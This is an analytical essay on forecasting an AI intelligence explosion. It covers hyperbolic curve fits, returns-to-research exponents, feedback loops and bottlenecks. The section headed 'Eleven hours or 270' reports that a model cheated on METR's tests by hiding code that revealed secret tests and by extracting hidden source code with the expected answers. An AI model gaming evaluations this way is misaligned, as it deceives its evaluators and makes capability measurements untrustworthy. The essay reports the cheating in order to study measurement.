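The last column is an exact hyperbola, with the same shape as von Foerster's population curve, but the underlying change is only steady improvement up to a perfect score. Ord gives this example in terms of the mean time between failures and calls it a "coordinate singularity", a term from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the hole's outer edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the choice of coordinates. Tasks per failure has the same kind of singularity in year 10, which comes only from the choice of measure.

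Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4* considers error rates as a measure of systems such as those that recognise images, and Felten thought them a clear, natural measure for many AI tasks. They are easy to interpret, but the table shows that the same error rates can suggest different patterns of progress. A rise in accuracy from 98 to 99 per cent can be read as a gain of one point, the same as the year before, or as a doubling of the work done between mistakes.

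Ord thinks METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the last column. An AI with an infinite horizon could still be bad at learning from little data or at having original ideas, abilities that METR's tests do not cover. Building its successor might also take as long as before. A singularity in the horizon would therefore be remarkable, but not necessarily a singularity in Good's sense.

The same caution applies to computing efficiency, which many feedback models use for A. Unlimited computing would solve many problems, but Ord doubts that it would be enough for tasks where no program can check whether an answer is good, since much recent progress has come from training on tasks with checkable answers.

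### A Tuesday in July 2034

In February 2026, Cam Pedersen published *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a countdown to the singularity that is precise to the millisecond. It is partly a joke, and Pedersen calls the project "unhinged", but the method is explicit enough to repeat and shows how the answer can depend on what is measured.

Pedersen collected five series:

- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models;
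- the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, on a logarithmic scale;
- the time between releases of leading models;
- the number of research papers in the past year about "emergent" behaviour in AI;
- the share of code written by the assistant Copilot, for which there were only two data points.

He fitted each series with a hyperbola, y = k/(t₀ − t) + c, where k and c could differ between series but the date t₀ was the same for all. The best-fitting t₀ was always the latest date he let the computer try. A hyperbola is almost a straight line when t₀ is very far away, and straight lines fitted most of the data well.

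So Pedersen tried each series separately, looking for one that fit best at a specific date and worse on either side. Only the count of papers did, and its date was a Tuesday in July 2034. Without that series, the date moved back to the edge of the search range. When a reader found that three of the exam scores were wrong, Pedersen corrected them and the date did not change. He concluded that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them is accelerating towards a singularity.

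The half about excitement is weaker than it looks, because the test does not distinguish a hyperbola from an exponential. Any series that curves upwards will have a best-fitting singularity date. For example, five years of data from an exponential that doubles every two years would give a date about six years after the midpoint of the data. The number of papers may simply have grown exponentially for a while, as it often does in a fashionable subject.

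The half of the result about machines depends on the scales used. Exam scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so they cannot follow a hyperbola for long, however much the models improve. The amount of text per dollar had risen by several powers of ten, and Pedersen took its logarithm before fitting, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. This was sensible, because one very cheap model would otherwise have dominated the fit. But if he had used a logarithmic scale for the number of papers and an ordinary one for text per dollar, he might have reported a singularity in text per dollar and none in the number of papers.

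### Eleven hours or 270

In June 2026, METR (2026) calculated three very different time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same set of test runs. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test or using a forbidden method to get a better result. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

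The horizon depends on how METR scores those attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

METR's usual method gives the lowest figure. That figure would place GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest figure is at least 24 times as large. At one doubling every 131 days, a 24-fold difference equals about 20 months of progress.

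None of the three rules is obviously right. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting them as successes can credit a model with a week's programming when it only found the answers. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the upper end of that interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

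METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks, based partly on other test scores from OpenAI and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a reasonable way to judge one model, but evaluators who use the trend to decide how capable a new model is cannot then use that model as evidence of whether the trend has changed.

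## How strong is the feedback from AI to AI research?

Charts of past AI progress don't show whether the returns exponent r is above 1, the threshold for a finite-time singularity in the standard equation. Economists have therefore tried to calculate r from two quantities they can estimate from human research: how much faster a field advances when more people work in it, and how much harder each advance is than the last.

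### Where the exponent comes from

Charles Jones combined these two quantities in a 1995 model of economic growth. Ord writes its central equation as

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.6, they make progress only about 1.5 times as fast, because some of them get in each other's way or discover the same thing. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts its growth rate by about 30 per cent.

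With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent on A is 1 − β. If ideas get harder to find at all, this exponent is below 1 and technology grows more slowly than exponentially. Jones suggested that technology has nevertheless kept growing exponentially because the population has too.

Now suppose that AI can do the research as well as people, and let A measure how efficiently its software uses computers. With a fixed amount of computing power C, doubling the efficiency lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers. The amount of research labour is then L = CA, and putting that into Jones's equation gives

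dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Since C is fixed, everything in front of A is a constant. This is the standard equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. The model has a singularity if λ is greater than β, that is, if the extra researchers more than make up for ideas getting harder to find.

In a hypothetical case where λ is 0.6, r is 1.1 if β is 0.5 and 0.9 if β is 0.7. In the table, efficiency starts at 1 in both cases and initially grows at a rate that would triple it every year if the rate stayed constant.

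| Years | Efficiency if β = 0.5 | Efficiency if β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 12 | 7.3 |
| 5 | about 2,900 | 80 |
| 9.1 | infinite | about 1,000 |

An error of 0.2 in β is enough to change the forecast from a singularity in nine years to no singularity. After one year, the two cases differ by only 13 per cent. Even the case without a singularity produces a thousandfold gain in nine years.

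Ord points out that in this model the amount of AI labour explodes while each AI researcher stays as clever as before, so it isn't really a model of an intelligence explosion. He regards the result as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. The model would therefore leave out the most important part of Good's idea.

### The same ratio can give different dates

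Economists rarely estimate λ and β separately. They usually estimate the ratio λ/β, which they call the return to research, and which many of them also write as r. A ratio above 1 means that λ is greater than β, so the threshold for a singularity is the same. The ratio is popular because it is easy to calculate. If research effort and technology both grow at steady rates, Jones's equation requires that

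λ/β = growth rate of technology / growth rate of research effort

To convert the ratio into the returns exponent, though, a forecaster also needs λ:

r = 1 + λ(1 − 1/ratio)

A ratio of 1.4 could come from λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, which gives r = 1.2, or from λ = 0.14 and β = 0.1, which gives r = 1.04. If efficiency initially grows threefold a year, the singularity comes after about four and a half years in the first case and 23 in the second. We could therefore use a good estimate of the ratio to determine whether the equation has a singularity and still be very uncertain about the date.

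Better statistical methods may not help. When research effort and technology have both grown smoothly, no method can separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of new ideas getting harder to find. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, calculated that 67 years of American data contain about as much information for this purpose as three independent observations.

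### Estimates from research by people

Those American data come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues (2020), the best-known work on the subject. They compared research effort with total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. They measured effort as spending on intellectual property divided by the wages of highly educated men. Between 1948 and 2014, effort grew by about 5.2 per cent a year and productivity by 1.4 per cent. Bloom and his colleagues estimated the return to research at about 0.32, far below the threshold. With λ = 1, r is about −1.1.

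Erdil and colleagues reanalysed the data with a model that allows for chance and got a similar ratio, about 0.25. They also tested whether research effort affected productivity, and could not rule out that it had no effect. In 6 of 100 resamplings of the data, λ was negative, which would mean that more research slows progress. Hardly anyone believes that, but Erdil and colleagues point out that the reasons for rejecting it have to come from outside the data.

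The problem may be the measure of research effort. Bloom and his colleagues had themselves dropped an attractive case, the falling price of light, because they did not know how to count the research behind the electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs that all contributed to it.

Chess software provides cleaner data. Stockfish is a free chess program whose developers test each proposed change on a shared network of computers. Erdil and colleagues measured effort by the number of tests run each day and converted the program's gains in Elo rating into efficiency, counting about 100 points as a doubling. For 2013 to 2024, they estimated λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48. The ratio is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, and r is about 0.92. This time the data showed that effort mattered. The estimate is below the threshold, but it is uncertain enough that the true value could be above it.

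Dividing the growth rates for Stockfish would have given a ratio of 2.4, well above the threshold. But this shortcut works only if effort and efficiency both grow steadily, and Stockfish improved abruptly in 2020 when it adopted a new method of judging positions. Whether the Stockfish estimate implies explosive progress or progress that fizzles out therefore depends on the method of calculation.

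Erdil and colleagues also studied four other kinds of software: computer vision; reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error; SAT solvers, which work out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true; and linear programming, which finds the best plan under fixed constraints. For each they had only one average rate of improvement, and they measured effort by counting paper authors. The ranges below are their 90 per cent intervals, except for the chess range, which is calculated from the standard error. The last two columns convert the ratio into the returns exponent.

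| Software | λ/β | 90 per cent range | r if λ = 0.5 | r if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.1 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 1.15 | 1.30 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 | 1.18 | 1.37 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 1.36 | 1.72 |

Four of the five best estimates are above the threshold of 1, but every range except the one for SAT solvers includes 1. The SAT solver range lies entirely above 1, but it rests on the weakest evidence. To estimate how fast SAT solvers improved, Erdil and colleagues combined the usual two-year doubling of hardware with a sentence in another paper's abstract, according to which better algorithms had at least as much impact as better hardware.

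Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because they assume that Jones's equation is right and that paper authors are the right people to count. The number of people working on the best programs could have grown much faster than the number in the whole field, in which case counting only them would have lowered the ratio.

All of these estimates describe human researchers, including the people who improve Stockfish. Applying the estimates to an intelligence explosion requires assuming that a growing population of AIs doing research would duplicate effort and run out of ideas at the same rate as people did. Copies of one AI model might duplicate each other's work more than people do, because they think alike, or less, because they can share everything they find.

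### What forecasters made of the estimates

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) used such estimates to argue that full automation of AI research could plausibly make software progress accelerate without any additional computing power. Their r is the ratio λ/β, so an r of 1.2 corresponds to a returns exponent of 1.08 if λ is 0.5, or 1.17 if λ is 1. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, built a simulation on the same basis that also includes the initial jump in speed when AI takes over the research and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

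According to Davidson and Houlden, both papers draw heavily on estimates that Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. Besiroglu also co-wrote the survey that includes the chess result. Agreement among these works is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate measurements would be.

Anson Ho, who also co-wrote the survey, has since argued that more analysis of the same history won't settle the matter. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) found suggestive but very uncertain evidence of increasing returns in AI software. They thought the data were weak and the models poorly specified, and called for experiments. One reader replied that it would be better to study what stops AI from doing real research tasks, such as its need for large amounts of data.

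### Measuring the loop in 2026

AI now does enough research for economists to look at the loop itself, and not only at chess programs and patents. But it does not yet do all the research, so doubling the efficiency of AI software does not double research effort. Suppose it multiplies effort by 2^φ instead, where φ is below 1 while people still do much of the work. The returns exponent is then 1 + λφ − β, and there is a singularity in the equation if

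φ × λ/β > 1

This is a compact form of the condition that *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) derives for a "self-sustaining acceleration". In such an acceleration, AI progress would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. Tom Cunningham works at METR, and most of his co-authors are academic economists.

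They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into a single scale. They estimated from past models that tripling the efficiency of AI software adds about seven points. They put λ/β at 1, because software efficiency and research effort had both roughly tripled each year. To reach the threshold, those seven points would therefore have to triple research productivity, an increase of about 15 per cent per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

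Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate of the actual gain. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold of 15 per cent. To reach the threshold, engineers would have had to become almost 12 times as productive.

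The fourfold figure is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. It comes from engineers' estimates of their own productivity, and research also depends on computing power for experiments, so it does not speed up as much as the engineers do. The engineers were also describing Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one in the 16-point comparison. When METR surveyed technical workers about their own productivity, the answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Using that range instead would lower the estimated gain to between 2 and 4 per cent per point.

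Ramez Naam has claimed that the feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to produce an explosion. Under Cunningham and colleagues' threshold, a gap that large would mean AI currently makes research about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, a range that overlaps with METR's survey. The engineers' fourfold figure implies that the loop would have to be less than twice as strong. Most of the disagreement could therefore be about how much AI helps researchers today, which laboratories could measure much better than they do.

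The threshold is uncertain too, mainly because nobody knows how fast AI software is improving. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of this rate by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, Anson Ho and colleagues, Parker Whitfill and colleagues, and Ho alone. The last column shows the threshold recalculated for each estimate, with everything else unchanged.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Threshold per point |
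|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | initial training, small models | 1.5-fold | 42% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | initial training, largest models | 2.5-fold | 18% |
| Ho and colleagues | initial training | 3-fold | 15% |
| Whitfill and colleagues | all of training | 3.5-fold | 13% |
| Ho alone | all of training | 10-fold | 7% |

With a tenfold yearly gain, the 9 per cent estimate would be above the threshold rather than below it. That doesn't mean an explosion has begun, because research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, which would make the return to research lower and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding models had risen a hundredfold in six months. Still, the conclusion that the loop is too weak depends on the size of the yearly gain, and published estimates of it differ widely.

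It also depends on averaging over 16 points. Suppose AI doubled engineers' productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four. The average gain would still be 9 per cent per point, but the gain over the last four would be 17 per cent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect that the gain per point is rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

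The laboratories' own figures are consistent with this, though none measures research progress directly. Anthropic said that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries. The company also compared Claude's choices of the next step in a research project with those of human researchers. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the Claude models of 2025, but Anthropic was evaluating its own model.

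An experiment at METR suggests that the feedback may be weaker. Cunningham and three colleagues had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, NanoGPT, a task on which human volunteers compete. The agents found some improvements very cheaply, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending, while people kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1 per cent. If AI research in general is like this, a laboratory could run a million more AI researchers and gain little, and economists' estimates of λ from human research would be too high. However, the result comes from one run on one task, and the human competitors had set a high standard.

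### A loop can double the pace without exploding

Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. If the estimate of 9 per cent per point is correct, φ is about 0.56, so doubling the efficiency of AI software raises research effort by nearly half. If research effort from outside the loop keeps tripling each year, growth in this version of the model does not explode. The growth rate settles at about 2.3 times what it would be without the feedback, so efficiency rises about twelvefold a year instead of threefold.

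METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by October 2026. A feedback loop well below the threshold might produce that increase, but it would also be consistent with a loop about to cross the threshold. The two cases differ in whether the pace would keep rising if a laboratory stopped adding staff and chips, and no laboratory has tried this.

### When two weak loops add up

Better AI can help design chips as well as improve software, and it earns money that pays for more chips. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) worked out when such feedback loops together produce explosive growth, and Cunningham and colleagues use this result.

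A simplified example shows the idea. Let S be the quality of software and H the quality of hardware, and suppose that each helps to improve the other:

dS/dt = S^0.8 H^0.3

dH/dt = H^0.8 S^0.3

If hardware stays fixed, software has an exponent of 0.8 and its growth gradually slows. The same is true of hardware if software stays fixed. But if they start level and rise together, the exponents of 0.8 and 0.3 add up to 1.1, and both reach infinity at a definite date. If the 0.3 were 0.1, the total would be 0.9 and there would be no singularity.

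When the fields differ, adding the exponents no longer works. Davidson and his co-authors instead put all the exponents into a table and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, a single number that plays the same role as the sum. Growth accelerates by itself if that number is above 1.

Showing that software feedback alone is too weak to cause an explosion therefore does not rule one out. The additional loops are slower, though, because they run through factories, sales and investment. Modelling them also requires several more estimates, including how much a given improvement in AI adds to economic output, for which Cunningham and colleagues found little direct evidence.

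### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who predict an intelligence explosion have mostly assumed sustained growth instead of defending it. He disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, which would take many rapid improvements in a row. Research normally slows down, he says, because good ideas become harder to find, the slowest step holds back the others, and physical limits eventually apply. He adds that performance on many tasks has risen much more slowly than the computing power behind it. An extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and he does not find it in the work of Chalmers or Nick Bostrom, the two philosophers who have defended the idea at length.

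This is a fair objection to the original argument of Good and Chalmers, which had no equivalent of β. If AI research had the same return as research across the American economy, even full automation would not produce an explosion.

But the fact that ideas get harder to find does not settle the question, because r depends on λ as well as β. In the standard example, Moore's law, Bloom and his colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. An 18-fold rise over about 43 years is a growth rate of only 7 per cent a year, while doubling every two years is a growth rate of about 35 per cent. The return to research is therefore about 5, and with λ = 1 the returns exponent would be 1.8. If the number of researchers had grown as fast as the number of transistors, the same equation would have predicted an explosion.

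That calculation is not strong evidence for an explosion, because critics have disputed Bloom's measure of research effort, particularly for Moore's law. But it does show that output per researcher can fall steeply even when the return is well above the threshold. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the more general point that each improvement can take more work than the last while progress speeds up in calendar time, provided that more contributors work in parallel or share their results better.

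Thorstad's comparison of performance with computing power is weaker because, as with chess ratings, the result depends on the scale used to measure performance. His point about the burden of proof is stronger, but it applies to both sides. Estimates of the return range from 0.3 to 5, so anyone who assumes a value above or below 1 needs to say which field AI research resembles and why.

### What a measurement today can't settle

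Even if laboratories opened their records and economists measured r exactly, they would know its value only for the levels of capability AI has reached so far. As Ord argues, those measurements can neither confirm an explosion nor rule one out unless we already know the form of the equation.

Suppose r is 1.1 until efficiency has risen a thousandfold, and 0.9 after that. If efficiency starts out growing threefold a year, r will stay at 1.1 for about four and a half years. Anyone who measures r in that time will predict a singularity in year 9, but the drop to 0.9 prevents it. If the two values are swapped, the first thousandfold gain takes nine years. Anyone who measures r in that time will conclude that the feedback is too weak for a singularity, but r then rises to 1.1 and the singularity arrives in year 27.

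The exponent could plausibly fall or rise over time. Cunningham and colleagues mention programs that already run at half their greatest possible efficiency. AI can double the efficiency of such a program only once, so a measured exponent above 1 may be temporary. An exponent below 1 can also rise, because φ increases as AI takes over more of the research.

Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and one below 1 as some evidence against. He would also look at whether the exponent is rising or falling, and at how far the generation time can fall. If the exponent is close to 1, even an accurate measurement of its present value is little help in predicting the long run, and no one today can measure AI accurately enough to tell 0.95 from 1.05.

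## What do simple models leave out?

The equations so far include only researchers, ideas and software. AI research also needs chips, electricity and time for experiments, and its effect on the world depends on whether anyone uses the results. These limits have different effects, though sceptics often conclude from just one of them that there can be no singularity. Some lower the returns exponent r, which can turn an explosion into ordinary growth. Others only delay the same growth, or stop it at a level so high that the limit hardly matters for the coming decades.

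### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued that research slows as it gets deeper into a complicated subject, because scientists need more and more specialised knowledge and their theories grow more complicated. They called this the "complexity brake". They were responding to Kurzweil's prediction that the singularity would arrive in 2045. Meeting that date, they thought, would require software based on a deep scientific understanding of human thought. Such understanding, they wrote, comes in unpredictable flashes and does not speed up on schedule.

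Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen did not seem to have read his book. His earlier *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* was more substantial. There he argued that the genome contains the brain's design and, without its repetitions, holds only 30 to 100 million bytes of information, so the design must be far simpler than the brain looks. But a short design can still be hard to understand. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) contrasts brain research with genome sequencing, where the last stretch of DNA was no harder to read than the first.

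Neither side foresaw how little AI progress would depend on understanding the brain. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists the argument's other routes to human-level software: duplicating a brain and creating an equivalent from scratch. The leading AI models of 2026 are much closer to the second. Engineers trained them on text without first working out how people think, so slow progress in neuroscience did not hold them back. This counts against Allen and Greaves's forecast, but AI research may still have a complexity brake of its own. Jones's equation already includes one as β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

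Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, proposed a much stronger limit on progress. The number of scientists had grown exponentially, but in his view science had advanced only linearly, and physics gained no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the fifty years before. He suggested that each discovery in a field multiplies the effort needed for the next. Exponentially growing resources would then produce only linear progress, and a self-improving AI with a fixed set of computers would slow almost to a halt.

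To test the idea, Chollet invented a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and a random cost. Researchers with equal budgets arrived one at a time, and each chose the most valuable set of discoveries that fit the budget. On average the first added 801 points of value, the second 310 and the third 246. He called this an exponential decline, but if the value had kept falling at the rate it fell from the first researcher to the second, the third would have added only 120.

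The running totals are 801, 1,111 and 1,357, so they grow roughly as the square root of the number of researchers. This also follows from the mathematics of the game, until about two thirds of the value is gone. A square root slows progress far too little to make it linear. If the number of researchers grows exponentially, total progress does too, at half the rate. An AI whose research effort rises in proportion to its knowledge would then advance at a steady pace instead of stalling. Scientific progress may still have been linear, but Chollet's model does not explain why. He presented the model without data, and later pointed to a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen as supplying some.

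Ramez Naam made a similar argument about AI that designs its own successor. If the difficulty of creating a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, a mind of intelligence 2 is four times as hard to create as one of intelligence 1. The gains then shrink from one generation to the next, and growth levels off. Gwern replied in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that Naam assumes fixed resources.

The table shows how much depends on that assumption. Every column uses Naam's square rule and starts with a machine of intelligence 1 that designs a successor of intelligence 2.

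| Generation | Each design starts afresh | Each design builds on the last | Starts afresh, but computing doubles each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 8 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 16 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 7.1 | 32 |
| Long run | never passes 4 | gains about 1.5 each time | doubles each time |

AI companies keep their earlier results and buy more chips every year, so the first column is the least realistic. But the growth in the last column comes from the extra computing power, which someone has to build.

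Gwern adds that a problem can be very hard to solve exactly but fairly easy to solve well enough. Finding the shortest route through a long list of cities is a famously hard problem, yet by 2007 programmers had found a route through 1.9 million cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Nobody knows whether good approximate solutions also exist for designing better AI.

### Chips, experiments and electricity

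In the software model of the previous section, doubling the efficiency of AI software lets a laboratory run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Those researchers also need chips for their experiments. Suppose research effort depends equally on the two:

effort = √(L × E)

Here L is the number of researchers and E is the computing power available for experiments. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the earlier model had r = 1.1 and a singularity. But if E is fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises effort by only 41 per cent, so r falls to 0.8 and the model no longer has a singularity.

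This result assumes that experiments do not need less computing as software improves. If they need proportionally less, E doubles along with L and the exponent returns to 1.1. Laboratories can test many ideas on small models, and those tests need less computing as software improves. They can judge other ideas only on the largest models, which tend to use whatever computing is available. Tom Davidson has argued that capable AI researchers could rely more on small experiments and choose them better.

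*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu (2025), uses data from four AI laboratories to examine whether a shortage of computing would hold back AI research. In one version of its model, researchers and computing are substitutes, so more of one can make up for a lack of the other. In another, which allows for the growing size of the largest AI models, they are complements, so a shortage of either would hold back research. The data do not show which version is right.

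The world's stock of AI computing is also growing. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, it has doubled every seven months since 2022. If that continued in the example with r = 0.8, software efficiency would eventually grow exponentially, doubling about every ten weeks. Scarce computing removes the finite-time singularity from this model, but growth would still be fast as long as chip production kept pace.

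Electricity limits how long AI computing can keep growing rapidly. If the computing done per watt doubles every two years, a stock of chips that doubles its computing every seven months needs twice the power every ten months. At that pace, AI would go from using 1 per cent of a fixed world electricity supply to using all of it in five and a half years. Either the growth of computing slows well before then, or power stations are built far faster than they are now. If the power supply grows at a steady rate, computing can grow no faster in the long run than that rate plus the rate of efficiency gains.

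### How high is the ceiling?

Physics sets limits of its own. For example, a conventional chip at room temperature must give off at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for every bit of information it erases. A modeller can put any such ceiling, C, into the standard equation with one extra factor:

dA/dt = kA^r (1 − A/C)

While A is far below C, the bracket is almost 1 and has almost no effect on growth. As A approaches C, the bracket falls to zero and growth stops. So a ceiling always prevents A from becoming infinite, but it may have little effect on earlier growth.

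With r = 1.5 and an initial growth rate of 10 per cent a year, A becomes infinite in year 20 if there is no ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000, A passes 500 in the middle of year 20. With a ceiling of a million, it passes 500,000 a few days before the end of that year. Only a low ceiling changes the forecast much. With a ceiling of 10, A reaches 5 after fourteen and a half years and has little growth left. It is true that nothing grows for ever, but this is nearly useless as an objection until the sceptic says how high the ceiling is.

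*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) argues for a low limit, at least on the ability to predict events. Many natural systems are chaotic, which means that tiny errors in measuring their present state grow exponentially. The paper's example is a single equation for the position of an object. Someone who measures the starting point to within a ten-billionth of a metre can predict the position for 49 seconds. Measuring a million times more accurately extends this to 74 seconds. Even the finest measurement that physics allows extends it to only about three times the original 49 seconds.

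This limit affects what capability can achieve, not how fast it grows, and the paper concludes that superintelligent machines may plan only slightly better than people. That conclusion seems too strong. By the paper's own account, a trader who sees five seconds further ahead can dominate a market. Many goals also don't require long-range prediction. A thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather, and most engineering likewise works by correcting errors as they arise.

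### When one technology replaces another

Kurzweil accepts that every technology levels off, but expects a new one to take over each time. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he argues that this happens because people use the methods from one stage of progress to create the next. In computing, transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. Modis draws an S-curve through the whole series of technologies, so the arrival of new ones also slows.

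A succession of S-curves can add up to almost any shape. Suppose each technology improves performance tenfold before it levels off, and the first takes ten years to do so.

- If each one also takes ten years, growth is exponential.
- If each takes a fifth less time than the last, infinitely many fit into 50 years and there is a finite-time singularity.
- If each takes a fifth longer, growth never ends but falls behind every exponential.

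If the gains instead shrink, to the square root of ten for the second technology, the fourth root of ten for the third and so on, performance never exceeds 100 times its starting level. So people in this dispute can agree that new technologies replace old ones and still disagree about whether performance has a limit.

Culpepper (2015), in *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, objects that something must cause an S-curve's ceiling, as limits on food and space do for animal populations, and that Modis never properly explains what causes it for technology. This is a good objection, since an S-curve without a cause is just another curve fitted to data. Culpepper's own view that ideas have no limit is less convincing, because turning ideas into AI takes chips and power, which are limited.

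Computing has the best records for a test. When the Australian economist John Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2005, a typical chip had hundreds of millions of transistors, and industry plans covered perhaps another hundredfold gain in computing power. He reposted the review in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion transistors, so people who expected progress to end with those plans were wrong.

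But Kurzweil's schedule slipped too. He had expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2020. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a graphics card released in 2020 for about $700, does 3 × 10¹³ standard calculations per second. At that price, $1,000 buys less than 1/200 of the speed he expected, a delay of about six years on his own trend. Counting the less precise arithmetic that AI often uses would narrow the gap but not close it. Progress also came mostly from running many silicon circuits in parallel, and quantum computers have not taken over.

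So far, computing has neither levelled off, as Modis expected of technology in general, nor kept to Kurzweil's timetable. Air speed records followed Kurzweil's rule for a while and then stopped following it. The rule describes what often happens, but a forecaster who relies on it still needs to name the next technology or acknowledge assuming that there is one.

### If 90 per cent of the work takes no time

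If a project takes 100 days and AI makes 90 days' worth of the work instant, the project still takes 10 days, so it goes only ten times as fast. If AI made that part of the work 100 times faster instead of instant, the project would take 10.9 days, which is less than a day longer.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2017), builds this idea into a model of growth. The model treats production as a set of tasks that complement one another, as a car needs both an engine and brakes. If machines become extremely good at some tasks, what those tasks produce becomes cheap, and people spend a growing share of their income on the rest. The tasks that are essential but hard to improve then limit how fast the economy grows.

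In a simplified version of their equation,

output = (0.9 M^ρ + 0.1 H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

M is how much machines get done on nine tenths of the tasks, H is how much people get done on the remaining tenth, and ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If the two are complements, ρ is negative, so M^ρ approaches zero as M goes to infinity, and output cannot exceed 0.1^(1/ρ) × H. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − ρ). If M and H both start at 1, the limits on output are as follows.

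| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Greatest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.33 | 3.2-fold |
| −1 | 0.5 | 10-fold |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 100-fold |
| −0.25 | 0.8 | 10,000-fold |
| 0 or more | 1 or more | no limit |

The 100-day project corresponds to ρ = −1. Sceptics who apply the tenfold figure to the whole economy assume that its tasks follow one another like the days of that project. If tasks can substitute for one another slightly more easily, the same bottleneck allows a hundredfold gain, which would be the largest economic change in history.

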